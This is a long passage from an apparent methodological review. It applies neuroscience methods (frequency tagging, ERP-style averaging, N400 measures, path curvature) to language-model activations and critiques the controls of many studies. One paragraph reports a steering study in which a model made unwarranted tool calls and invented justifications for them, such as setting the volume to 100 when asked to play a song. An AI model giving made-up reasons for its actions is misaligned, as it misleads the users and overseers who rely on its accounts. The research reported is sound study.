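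The test in step 4 may also miss some neurons that respond at the sentence rate. An and colleagues say it uses the real part of the amplitude. If they mean the real part of $X_{1\,\mathrm{Hz}}$, and the text starts with the first word of a sentence, the test at the sentence rate compares only the first and third words, so a neuron that responded only to the second word of every sentence would fail it.

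Their experiment with more natural sentences supports the harmonic explanation. For sentences of eight words or syllables, they found peaks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 Hz. For sentences of nine, the peaks moved to about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. A nine-word sentence at four words per second repeats at $4/9 = 0.44$ Hz, and the other three peaks are two, three and four times that. A neuron that reacts only to the start of each sentence would therefore produce all four peaks without representing phrases. They instead interpret the individual peaks as linguistic units, for instance 1.33 Hz as three-syllable phrases and 0.89 Hz as half-sentences between pauses.

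The selection of neurons has problems too. About 5% of neurons that ignore sentence structure should pass the shuffling test by chance. The second threshold is relative, so it selects some neurons almost regardless of the data. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores at the two rates were unrelated, about 4.5% of neurons would exceed the threshold for at least one rate. The shuffling test should remove some of these, but the maximum of 4.5% in Llama 3.1 is still unimpressive by comparison.

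The maxima also do not support a comparison between models. The threshold depends on the mean and standard deviation of the model's own neurons across all layers, so a model with stronger responses everywhere would also have a higher threshold. A high maximum shows that the selected neurons are concentrated in one layer. The fall from 11% to 4.5% may mean that they are spread more evenly across layers in Llama 3.1. A fixed threshold, or one set by the same procedure on an untrained network, would allow a fairer comparison.

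The similarity scores between models and brains need the same caution. An and colleagues measured how much the spectra differed between six conditions, for each model layer and each electrode site, then correlated the layer's differences with the site's. For each layer, they averaged the 100 highest site correlations. On the sentence recordings, the left-hemisphere averages were 0.654 for GPT-2, 0.645 for Llama 2 and 0.514 for Llama 3.1. Six conditions give only 15 pairs, so correlations between unrelated sets of differences would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Among 1,000 unrelated sites, the 100 highest correlations would average roughly 0.47.

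An and colleagues also tested whether model spectra could predict the brain responses in held-out data. The differences between models nearly disappeared. On sentences, the left-hemisphere scores were 0.472 for Llama 2 and 0.463 for Llama 3.1, while on phrases Llama 3.1 scored higher. This analysis again averaged the 100 best sites, so even these held-out scores have no clear chance level.

### The lexical explanation

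The dispute over frequency tagging began with the brain data. In 2018 Frank and Yang showed that a simple model that represented only individual words, not phrases or sentences, could reproduce the spectra from Ding and colleagues' experiment. Words of the same kind recur at fixed positions in the experiment's materials, so a system that merely responds differently to nouns and verbs will repeat its response at the phrase and sentence rates.

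In all 50 of An and colleagues' English sentences, the second word is a noun and the third is a verb, as in "sly fox stole eggs" and "huge waves hit ships". So the noun and verb rows of the table above show the pattern that Frank and Yang's explanation predicts.

An and colleagues used the random word order in step 5 to address this problem. It keeps the same words but prevents any part of speech from recurring at a fixed position. This control can rule out some explanations of the peaks. The peaks would remain after shuffling if a neuron's activation simply alternated from one position to the next regardless of content, or if the peaks came from the vocabulary alone.

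But shuffling breaks up both the phrases and the regular sequence of parts of speech. Both explanations predict peaks for the original sentences and none for the shuffled ones, so the control can't distinguish between them. An and colleagues themselves write that it isolates the "syntactic and lexical contribution". Subtracting the shuffled result doesn't help either, because a pure noun detector would also show a large difference and could be classed as a phrase neuron.

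A more informative control would reorder every sentence in the same way, for example "rat fat fear sensed" and "fox sly eggs stole". Parts of speech would still recur at fixed positions, but the original phrases would be gone. A noun detector would keep its peak at the phrase rate, while a neuron that depends on grammatical phrases should show a much weaker peak or none. One could also apply the procedure to the word vectors at the model's input, before attention has combined any words. Peaks there would come from the words themselves, so only what later layers add could be evidence of phrase structure.

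## Averaging activations around events

Frequency tagging requires phrases and sentences to recur at a fixed rate, which is rare outside experiments. When events come at irregular intervals, neuroscientists cut out the stretch of the recording around each event, line the stretches up and average them. They call the result an event-related potential (ERP). *Understanding language-elicited EEG data by predicting it from a fine-tuned language model* (2019) describes ERPs as stereotyped responses, time-locked to the presentation of a word, that researchers take as markers of semantic or syntactic processing. The same procedure works on activation series, but averaging removes something different from them than it does from brain recordings.

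### What the average removes

Suppose readers see $N$ unexpected words. The voltage at time $\tau$ after word $i$ is the response $s(\tau)$ plus unrelated brain activity and measurement noise:

$$x_i(\tau) = s(\tau) + n_i(\tau)$$

The analyst first subtracts the baseline, the average voltage just before each word, to remove slow drift. If the noise is independent from word to word and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averaging over $N$ words reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 words, noise of 10 microvolts falls to 1 microvolt, and a response of a few microvolts becomes visible.

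A model run is deterministic, so it has no $n_i$. The stretches differ because they come from different texts:

$$h_{e_i+\tau} = s(\tau) + c_i(\tau)$$

Here $e_i$ is the position of event $i$ and $c_i$ is the contribution of the surrounding text. Averaging removes $c_i$ only if the surrounding text is unrelated to the event, and the two are usually related. Suppose a unit has the value 1 in algebra and 0 elsewhere. If 60% of the places where a model backtracks are in algebra, compared with 30% of all tokens, the unit averages 0.6 around backtracking and 0.3 overall, even if it has nothing to do with backtracking. Collecting 10,000 events instead of 100 gives a more precise estimate of this misleading difference but doesn't reduce it.

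Subtracting a baseline would remove the difference in this example, but it can also remove real effects. A word that a model generates is more like a person's button press than a word shown to them on a screen, where the response of interest comes afterwards, because the activations before the generated word help to produce it. Suppose a unit rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the ten tokens before the model writes "Wait" and then stays at 1. If the baseline is the average over the last five of those tokens, it is 0.8, so after subtraction the unit appears to rise by only 0.2. For generated text, it is safer to compare each event with a similar position where the event did not happen.

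### A procedure for models

1. Define the event by a rule, such as a particular token, the end of a sentence or a label from another model, and check a sample by hand.
2. Choose the window of positions around the event before looking at the results, or choose it on half the texts and test it on the other half.
3. Pair each event with a comparison position $m_i$ that has the same token, a similar place in the text and similar surprisal.
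4. Subtract, then average within each text and across texts: $\bar d(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(h_{e_i+\tau} - h_{m_i+\tau}\big)$.
5. Randomly swap event and comparison within pairs, swapping all the pairs of a text together, and repeat many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

EEG researchers also have to choose the window carefully. Yan (2019), in *A Framework for Decoding Event-Related Potentials from Text*, warns that averaging over a wide window can hide brief effects, and that choosing an analysis after inspecting the plots gives researchers too much freedom. Fixed offsets cause a further problem in language models because sentences differ in length. The token ten positions before an event may be at the start of the previous sentence in one text and in the middle of it in another, which blurs the average.

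Matching on the token matters because a token's own vector can dominate the activation. To study what precedes "Wait", for example, one can compare full stops before "Wait" with full stops before "So". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If positions aren't matched on surprisal, a unit that responds to any unexpected token could seem to detect one kind of event. But an analyst who studies how a model comes to write "Wait" shouldn't match on the probability of "Wait", since that probability is part of the effect.

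*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of reasoning traces (the working that some models write before they answer), illustrates why position matters. In the last stretch of traces on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the probability of a revision-heavy state was 1.6–1.7% when the final answer was correct and 9.5–9.9% when it was wrong. If half the traces were wrong, about 85% of the late revision would come from them, so activations averaged around late backtracking would mostly reflect failed attempts.

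Events that occur close together need regression. Suppose each backtracking word raises a unit by 1 immediately and by 0.5 four tokens later, and half of these words have another one four tokens after them. If the effects add up, the simple average at an offset of four is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, twice the true response. A regression estimates all the responses together:

$$x_t = \mu + \sum_k\sum_\tau \beta_k(\tau)\,e_k(t-\tau) + \gamma\,u_t + \varepsilon_t$$

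The indicator $e_k(t)$ is 1 where an event of type $k$ occurs and 0 elsewhere, $u_t$ is surprisal, and the curve $\beta_k(\tau)$ replaces the average. Brain researchers use regression in a similar way. *Bayesian Modeling of Language-Evoked Event-Related Potentials* (2022) relates ERP amplitude to the surprisal of 1,931 words in 205 ordinary sentences, so the analysis doesn't need sentences with deliberate violations. The equation assumes that responses add up, which is only approximately true in a transformer because attention weights must sum to 1, so more attention to one event leaves less for another nearby.

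### One context, two continuations

Models allow a cleaner design, in which the same context continues in two ways. For example, "The baker near the school bakes" can end in "bread" or "sunlight". In a left-to-right model, every activation up to and including "bakes" is identical in the two runs, so the difference before the event is exactly zero and no baseline is needed. A single pair gives an exact difference, and averaging over many pairs shows which part of it is common to all contexts. Brain experiments can't do this, because reading the context once affects how a person reads it the second time.

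The difference at the last word still includes the difference between the words themselves. A second context in which their roles are reversed can remove it, such as "The curtains let in" followed by "sunlight" or "bread". With $A$ for the baker context and $B$ for the curtains,

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h_{A,\text{sunlight}} - h_{A,\text{bread}}\big) + \big(h_{B,\text{bread}} - h_{B,\text{sunlight}}\big)\Big]$$

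cancels anything that depends only on the word or only on the context. What remains is the effect of a poor fit between the two. If both versions then continue with the same words, the analyst can also follow the effect at later positions. Skrill and Norman-Haignere's word swaps used this kind of pairing, but they averaged the absolute size of the differences. Averaging signed differences would show whether the activations move in a consistent direction.

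Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025, *In Machina N400*) built 760 pairs like the baker sentences and ran them through Phi-2, a 32-layer model. For each layer, they averaged a sentence's activations over all tokens and units to get a single number, then trained a classifier to recognise implausible endings from that number. The classifier beat chance (an AUROC of 0.5) in layers 18 to 30, with a peak of 0.723 in layer 22. They see a parallel with human reading, in which the response to a semantic anomaly comes relatively late.

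This analysis loses most of the advantage of pairing because the two sentences differ only from the last word on, so averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the effect with identical activations. This could hide a weak effect in earlier layers. The endings also differ in length, typically by one or two tokens. If a large first-token spike survived the scaling, the average would depend on the sentence's length, because the spike is divided by the number of tokens. The plausible and implausible nouns are also different words, and Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou mention that vocabulary overlap between training and test sentences could inflate the result. A better test would use the vector at the last word, with each noun appearing in both plausible and implausible sentences.

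### The N400 as a change in activations

The N400 is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word's meaning doesn't fit the context. Rabovsky, Hansen and McClelland proposed in 2018 that it reflects how much the word changes a reader's representation of the sentence's meaning. They trained a small recurrent network, the Sentence Gestalt model, to answer questions about events described in artificial sentences. Their stand-in for the N400 at word $n$ was the total change in its 100 hidden units:

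$$\mathrm{SU}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \big|a_i(n) - a_i(n-1)\big|$$

This semantic update reproduced 16 known N400 effects, including the effects of rare and repeated words. It also reproduced the puzzling finding that an absurd sentence such as "At breakfast, the eggs eat" barely increases the N400. In the network, reversing the roles like this raised the update by about 0.2, compared with about 1.4 for a verb that didn't fit breakfast at all.

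*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) proposes a related account in which the N400 is proportional to the shift between two probability distributions, one before the word and one after a first, shallow interpretation of it. It also describes a rival network model, in which change in a layer that retrieves word meanings simulates the N400 and change in a layer that integrates them simulates the P600, a later positive voltage.

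*Meaning in brains and machines* (Lindborg and Rabovsky, 2021) applied the idea to natural sentences and the large language model GPT-2. In one quantitative and four qualitative experiments, changes in the model's internal activations corresponded to several N400 effects but not all of them.

The measure means something different in GPT-2. The Sentence Gestalt model passes its hidden state from word to word, so $a(n) - a(n-1)$ is an update of that state. GPT-2 has no such recurrent state, so $h_t - h_{t-1}$ only compares the vectors of two different tokens. After "coffee with cream and", the steps to "sugar" and "dog" both start from the vector at "and", and one may be longer just because the two nouns have different word vectors. Measuring the same distances at the model's input would show how much of the effect the word vectors alone explain. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden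 States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) uses a related measure, the distance between a word's vector in GPT-2 and a straight-line extrapolation from the vectors of the words before it.

Surprisal is the main alternative to activation change as a predictor of the N400. Michaelov and colleagues found that GPT-3 surprisal accounted for N400 amplitude better than human predictability scores, plausibility ratings or the similarity between the final word and its context. However, *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* reports that, in data from three German experiments, surprisal captured neither the N400 nor the P600 consistently and was affected by simple word association, particularly in smaller models. Rabovsky and Lopopolo found that semantic update and surprisal each explained part of the N400 after controlling for the other, and that the measure that fitted best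 varied between people. These studies test which quantity the brain's voltage reflects, and use language models only to calculate the candidates.

We can learn somewhat more about models by comparing their layers. *LLMs Electrified* compared model layers with a German ERP experiment using representational similarity, which tests whether stimuli that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. Earlier layers correlated more with word association, and deeper layers with how expected a word was. This finding is about the model and could be obtained without brain data. The N400 correlation was already stronger in early and intermediate layers, and both the N400 and P600 correlations continued to rise in deeper ones. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (2025) reports that middle-to-high layers align with the N400.

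Neither result shows that a model performs the computation behind the N400. A layer's activations and the brain's voltage may correlate because both respond to how expected a word is. Layer order is also a doubtful substitute for time. If correlations with an earlier and a later brain response both keep rising with depth, depth does not indicate which response came first.

### Activations before a model backtracks

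Reasoning models often interrupt their working with "Wait" and then check or revise it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to computing an ERP for these moments. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by further training of Llama 3.1 8B, and used GPT-4o to mark where this backtracking began in 300 traces. They averaged the residual stream at a chosen offset from those points, first within each trace and then across traces, and subtracted the average over a larger set of positions that included the events. They then steered the model by adding the resulting vector to its activations during generation, and counted words such as "wait".

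In layer 10, vectors from 13 to 8 tokens before the event worked best, outperforming those from the event itself. This window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting a pre-event baseline, as in EEG, could have removed this signal.

Ward and colleagues also fed the same traces to the original Llama model and averaged its activations. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the reasoning model's vector. Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither had this effect on the original model. They conclude that further training gave an existing direction a new use. The original model's vector did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", which supports their view that it represents something more abstract.

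Adding the model's overall mean activation, or vectors from deductive steps and problem set-ups, had much less effect. But random noise had some effect, so part of the increase may be a general reaction to disturbance. The direction was also present in much of the text where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent before backtracking. The procedure does not match events and comparison positions by token, location in the trace or surprisal, so the average may contain features of the contexts where backtracking typically occurs as well as its cause.

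*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower event, a sentence in which the model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. In three models with 32 billion parameters, 84–89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the proposals made partway through a trace, compared with roughly 2% or less of final proposals.

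They computed two directions from averages at these events. The commitment direction is the mean activation at final proposals minus the mean at earlier ones. Final proposals come last by definition, so this direction may partly encode position. For the confidence direction, they added the same unfinished sentence after every proposal, asking for confidence from 0 to 9, and recorded activations at its last token. The direction is the mean for 100 high-confidence proposals minus the mean for 100 low-confidence ones. The recorded token was always the same, but its position varied. Because confidence tends to rise along a trace, this direction may also partly encode position.

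The table shows the difference in two outcomes between adding each direction and subtracting it. Each difference is for the version of the direction that worked best on that outcome.

| Model | Probability of backtracking: confidence direction | Probability of backtracking: commitment direction | Stated confidence: confidence direction | Stated confidence: commitment direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
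| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 points | 0.6 points |

The confidence direction influenced backtracking about as strongly as a direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction had little influence on stated confidence. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after a proposal partway through the response, the models made 4.18 fewer further proposals on average and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens. However, confidence only weakly predicted whether the unaltered models would stop. The correlation was 0.15 across all proposals, although it could not have exceeded 0.59 because final proposals are rare.

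### Decisions before the reasoning begins

The event can also be the start of the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice between calling an external tool, such as a weather service, and answering without one. They recorded activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token and trained a linear classifier on them to predict the eventual choice. Across the two models and two benchmarks, its AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, accuracy fell, but it returned to nearly 100% by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

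High accuracy doesn't prove that the model has made its choice at that point. The prompt lists the available tools, and the list is sometimes empty. A classifier could succeed by detecting that no suitable tool exists, even if the model hasn't yet used that information. Training a classifier on the prompt's text alone would show how predictable the choice is without activations.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also averaged the activations before tool calls and, separately, before other responses, then steered with the difference between the two averages. At the strongest setting, this changed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered towards or away from a call. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. When steering produced an unwarranted tool call, the model often invented a justification. In one case,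 the model was asked to play a song but had only a volume control, and it set the volume to 100.

The direction therefore influences the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that the influence comes from the moment before reasoning, because the researchers added the vector throughout the prompt and the response. Adding it only at the position where they had recorded it would test the claim about timing.

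### Alignment without averaged activations

Other studies line up data on events but average something else, or only count what happens nearby. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used the same reasoning model as Ward and colleagues. They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns features shared by two models, on the reasoning model and its original version. They then cut 620 traces just before the first "wait" and estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if each of the 32,768 features were zero:

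$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

Here $M$ is the probability of "wait" in any spelling. Averaging $m_j$ over traces identified the 50 features that promote the word most and the 50 that suppress it most. The average measures a feature's effect on the output, so a feature can be very active before "wait" and still score near zero.

Troitskii and colleagues steered with all 100 features on a single problem, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. Some promoting features made the model repeat "wait" endlessly. Several suppressing features produced recognisable changes, such as returning to the first approach or expressing uncertainty. They then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems, of which the unsteered model had solved 81:

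| Feature | Estimated effect on "wait" | Problems solved | Change in median length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 188 | Suppresses | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61 | +45% |

All four made the answers longer, whether they promoted or suppressed "wait". Any disturbance may therefore lengthen the answers, and repeating the test with a random direction of the same size would check this.

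*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) aligned uses of "wait" with changes in the model's answer. The researchers cut traces at successive points, asked the model for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct one. They defined the jump as the point where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, the s1.1 model used "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the DeepSeek model. But a "wait" before the jump was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% within 384 tokens in the DeepSeek model as in s1.1.

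Aligning curves on their largest rise can mislead, because every fluctuating series has one. The aligned curves will show a step even if the series is a random walk. To test whether "wait" clusters around jumps, one could compare its counts there with its counts around a random point in each trace. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead looked for sudden shifts in the final answer that classifiers predicted from DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's activations. Classifiers that used one token at a time performed near chance, while those that combined many positions succeeded, so an average at a single position can miss information spread over the model's cache. They then tested whether a 20% shift in the predicted answer's probability occurred within 10 reasoning steps of a reconsideration, a sudden realisation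 or backtracking. For DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in other windows. This pattern disappeared on harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the shift. Using different windows and thresholds changed the results substantially.

| Study | Event | What the researchers aligned | Average of activations at the event? |
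| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward and colleagues | Start of backtracking | Residual stream at several offsets | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | Proposed answer | Residual stream at one position | Yes |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Start of reasoning | Residual stream at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it | Yes, but only at the first position |
| Troitskii and colleagues | First "wait" | Each feature's effect on "wait" | No, an average of effects |
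| Hwang and colleagues | Largest rise in answer probability | Positions of "wait" | No |
| Boppana and colleagues | Shift in the predicted answer | Labelled reasoning steps | No |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | Implausible last word | One number per sentence | No, an average over the whole sentence |

Three of these seven studies average activations at an event, and only Ward and colleagues compare averages from several offsets. They plot the effect of steering at each offset, not the average activation. None of the seven reports the equivalent of a standard ERP figure, which would show the mean activation at every offset for both events and matched comparison positions, with an error band calculated over texts.

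## The shape of the path: curvature and projections

Geometric methods describe how activations move from one token position to the next. They measure the length of the steps, the angles between them and the shape of the path when projected onto a few axes. Several studies from 2026 link these measures to prediction, human reading and correct reasoning. Some of their results look different when compared with the values that a series without any special structure would give.

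### Speed and curvature

Let $x_t$ be the vector at position $t$ in one layer. The step from there to the next position is $v_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, and its length $\|v_t\|$ is the speed. Curvature is the angle between successive steps:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}$$

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight, and 180° means it doubles back. Rotating the axes of the residual stream changes neither measure. Subtracting a text's mean vector doesn't either, because the mean cancels in every step.

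Massive activations distort both step length and turning angle. The path jumps to the token with the massive activation and then straight back, which gives two enormous steps and an angle close to 180° between them. Dropping every step to or from such a token avoids this distortion.

Some papers use the same formula along an axis other than token position. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026), for example, computes curvature over successive layers for each word, which does not measure movement along the text.

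### The angle to expect by chance

Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 90° may seem the natural baseline. But successive steps are not unrelated. Both contain $x_{t+1}$, the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. For a stationary series with a total variance of 1 and autocorrelations $c_1$ and $c_2$ at lags 1 and 2, multiplying out gives

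$$\mathbb{E}\|v_t\|^2 = 2(1-c_1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[v_t\cdot v_{t+1}] = 2c_1 - c_2 - 1$$

The expected cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{2c_1-c_2-1}{2(1-c_1)} = -\frac12 + \frac{c_1-c_2}{2(1-c_1)}$$

This replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which works well if the vectors have similar lengths and spread over many dimensions. The right-hand side shows that the cosine depends only on how much the correlation drops from lag 1 to lag 2 compared with its drop from lag 0 to lag 1, so the level of correlation doesn't matter.

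| Series | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Cosine | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent points | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 120° |
| Independent points plus a constant that makes up 90% of the variance | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 120° |
| Correlation multiplied by 0.2 with each token | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.4 | 114° |
| Correlation multiplied by 0.9 with each token | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.05 | 93° |
| Random walk (independent steps) | – | – | 0 | 90° |
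| Alternation between two points | −1 | 1 | −1 | 180° |

If the correlation shrinks by a factor $r$ with each token, the cosine is $-(1-r)/2$, which lies between −0.5 and 0 for any positive $r$. A negative cosine is therefore normal when the correlation fades smoothly. Only a cosine below −0.5 suggests zigzagging, because it occurs only when $c_2$ exceeds $c_1$. Each vector then resembles the one two positions back more than the one just before it.

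This matters for a claim in *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026). Anderson had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters write out their reasoning on problems in law, science, code and mathematics, with up to 512 tokens per answer. For each answer, Anderson averaged the cosine between successive steps in the final layer and called the result coherence. Coherence was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation in transformer reasoning and suggests that attention and the MLPs pull in opposite directions.

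A series with a lag-1 correlation of 0.2 that fades by the same factor with each further token doesn't oscillate, yet the formula above gives it a coherence of exactly −0.4. More generally, a coherence of −0.4 means that the correlation falls a fifth as much from lag 1 to lag 2 as from lag 0 to lag 1. The measured paths are slightly smoother than a random ordering of unrelated points, which would give −0.5. The value may be so uniform because final-layer vectors mainly serve to predict the next token, and that prediction changes almost completely from one token to the next. The proposed mechanism also concerns the wrong axis, because attention and MLPs alternate across layers, while the measured steps run from token to token. Shuffling each answer's vectors would be a simple check, since it should lower the coherence to about −0.5 but would raise it to that value if the paths oscillated.

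The same baseline applies to longer time steps. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) takes one vector per conversation turn and interprets a cosine near 0 between successive changes as "orthogonal, non-reversing updates". Unrelated turns would give a cosine of about −0.5, so a value near 0 means that the conversation's representation drifts instead of jumping about.

### Why a straight path might help prediction

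The idea that predictive systems straighten their paths comes from research on vision. In a video of a white dot that moves one pixel to the right per frame, the pixels of each frame form a vector with a 1 in a new place, and successive steps between these vectors meet at 120°, just as they do for independent points. The same video becomes a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate, if each frame is described by the dot's position instead. In 2019 Hénaff and colleagues reported that human visual perception straightens natural videos, and in 2021 they found similar straightening in the visual cortex of primates. The temporal straightening hypothesis is that language models learn to do the same with text because their training rewards prediction.

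How straight must a path be before this helps? Suppose that all steps have length $s$ and that one guesses the next point by continuing a fraction $\alpha$ of the last step. The expected squared error is

$$s^2\,(1 - 2\alpha\cos\theta + \alpha^2)$$

Guessing that the next point equals the current one ($\alpha = 0$) gives an error of $s^2$. Full extrapolation ($\alpha = 1$) beats this only for angles below 60°. The best choice is $\alpha = \cos\theta$, which gives an error of $s^2\sin^2\theta$. This error is largest at 90°. At 120° the best guess is half a step backwards, because an unusual point tends to be followed by a more typical one. So when the angle falls from 120° to 95°, the last step becomes less useful for predicting the next one, relative to the length of the steps. Continuing in the same direction starts to help only below 90°. A fall in curvature therefore isn't enough to show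 that a model extrapolates, because the angle it reaches also matters.

### Straightening in language models

Hosseini and Fedorenko applied the hypothesis to language models in 2023. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) summarises the 2023 results as showing that curvature was close to chance in early layers and fell to a minimum in the middle of the network, particularly for more predictable text.

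Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, extended this to the base version of Gemma-2-27B. They defined straightening as the average angle in the first layer minus the average angle in a later one. On 600 story passages, straightening grew through the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and shrank towards the output. The effect diminished when they shuffled the tokens of each passage before running the model on it, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

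Straightening summarises the first two lags of the autocorrelation function, so this result overlaps with what autocorrelation already shows. Middle layers carry more information from earlier words. If that information fades gradually over a few tokens, $c_1 - c_2$ grows relative to $1 - c_1$ and the angle falls, even if the model isn't extrapolating.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether paths straighten as a model learns from its context. They placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and had the model read a random walk over it, up to 1,024 tokens long. Within it they inserted a test walk, a new sequence of five words that also followed the grid. With a long context, the model gave higher scores to grid neighbours than to other words, and the path over the test walk was 0.75 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) straighter than with a short context. This difference was the same when the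 test walk had already appeared once early in the context, so copying doesn't explain it.

In a harder version with a hidden grid, each of 16 grid points stood for a group of related words, and the model received only one word drawn at random from the current group. Paths straightened again with a long context ($d = 1.16$), even for word-to-word transitions that had never appeared in the context ($d = 0.6$).

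These experiments are good evidence that straightening accompanies learning, but weaker evidence for extrapolation. Suppose the model comes to represent the words by their places on the grid. Away from the edges, a random walk continues straight, turns or doubles back with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its average cosine is 0. Learning the map would then move the angle from about 120° towards 90°, even though the direction of one step doesn't predict the direction of the next. The two conditions also differ in position, since the short-context tests fell within the first 64 tokens and the long-context tests within the last 64. A long context with the same words in random order would control for that.

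Average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words across five context lengths, but this means little because both rise as the context gets longer.

The picture changed when the model had to infer a task from examples, such as naming a country's capital. Hosseini and colleagues measured straightening separately in each part of the examples:

| Task | Part of the example | Change in straightening with more examples |
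| --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | Question | Sharp drop after the first example ($d = 2.18$), then little change |
| Country to capital | Line break and "A:" | Steady rise |
| Country to capital | Answer | No clear change |
| Riddles | Question | No clear change ($d = 0.18$) |
| Riddles | Answer options | Rise ($d = 1.8$) |
| Riddles | Answer | Drop ($d = 1.0$) |

Paths straightened most consistently over the fixed formatting, which becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions. They did not straighten over the answers, even for the capitals, where the researchers analysed only cases the model got right. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of learning from context and that only some of them straighten the path. Straightness is therefore not a general sign that a model has understood a task.

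### Curvature and the model's uncertainty

If straight paths are easier to continue, a model should be more certain of the next token after a straight stretch than after a bend. King and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. For each token, they averaged the last three angles and compared the result with the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. The correlation was positive and peaked near the layers with the lowest curvature, at about 0.15, which means curvature accounts for about 2% of the variance in entropy there. In Pythia, the correlation appeared during training and rose sharply after about 0.7% of the 300 billion training tokens, when curvature in the early and middle layers also fell.

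They then changed curvature directly. In a middle layer, they moved a single token's vector in 300 different ways, each time by 20% of the local step length, and recorded the changes in curvature and entropy. Movements within the plane of the last two steps gave the strongest relationship, with more curvature leading to more entropy. Movements along the main directions of the text's own steps also produced this relationship. Random movements and movements along the main directions of the activations in general had no reliable effect.

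The last comparison is the most useful because it shows that moving a vector in an arbitrary direction that the data occupy isn't enough. The random movements are a poor control because they hardly change the angle. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units, so a random movement of 20% of a step has a component of only about 0.7% of a step in the plane of the angle. King and colleagues reweighted the results to match the sizes of the curvature changes, but they capped the weights at a factor of 10, so some mismatch may remain.

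A second difficulty is that moving the current vector within that plane also moves it towards or away from the preceding tokens' vectors. This changes the vector's content as well as the angle, and either change could affect the prediction. Moving one of the earlier vectors instead would change the same angle and leave the current vector intact. The result also held only in the middle layers. In late layers of Pythia, the relationship reversed and the movements disrupted the ranking of candidate tokens.

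In the final experiment, small GPT-2 models trained on 100 million tokens with an extra penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8 made slightly more certain (lower-entropy) predictions than ordinary models on all three test sets. Models rewarded for curvature made less certain predictions on two of the three. This comparison covered only sentences where the curvature had changed in the intended direction, so it may overstate the average effect. The loss on validation text hardly differed between the models, so the lower entropy did not mean better prediction.

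Straightening is more clearly useful in models that plan by predicting their own future states, because these models extrapolate in activation space by design, whereas a language model only has to output the next token. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) describes a penalty of $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between successive steps, and reports better planning, most clearly on two of its tasks.

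### Departures from the path and human reading

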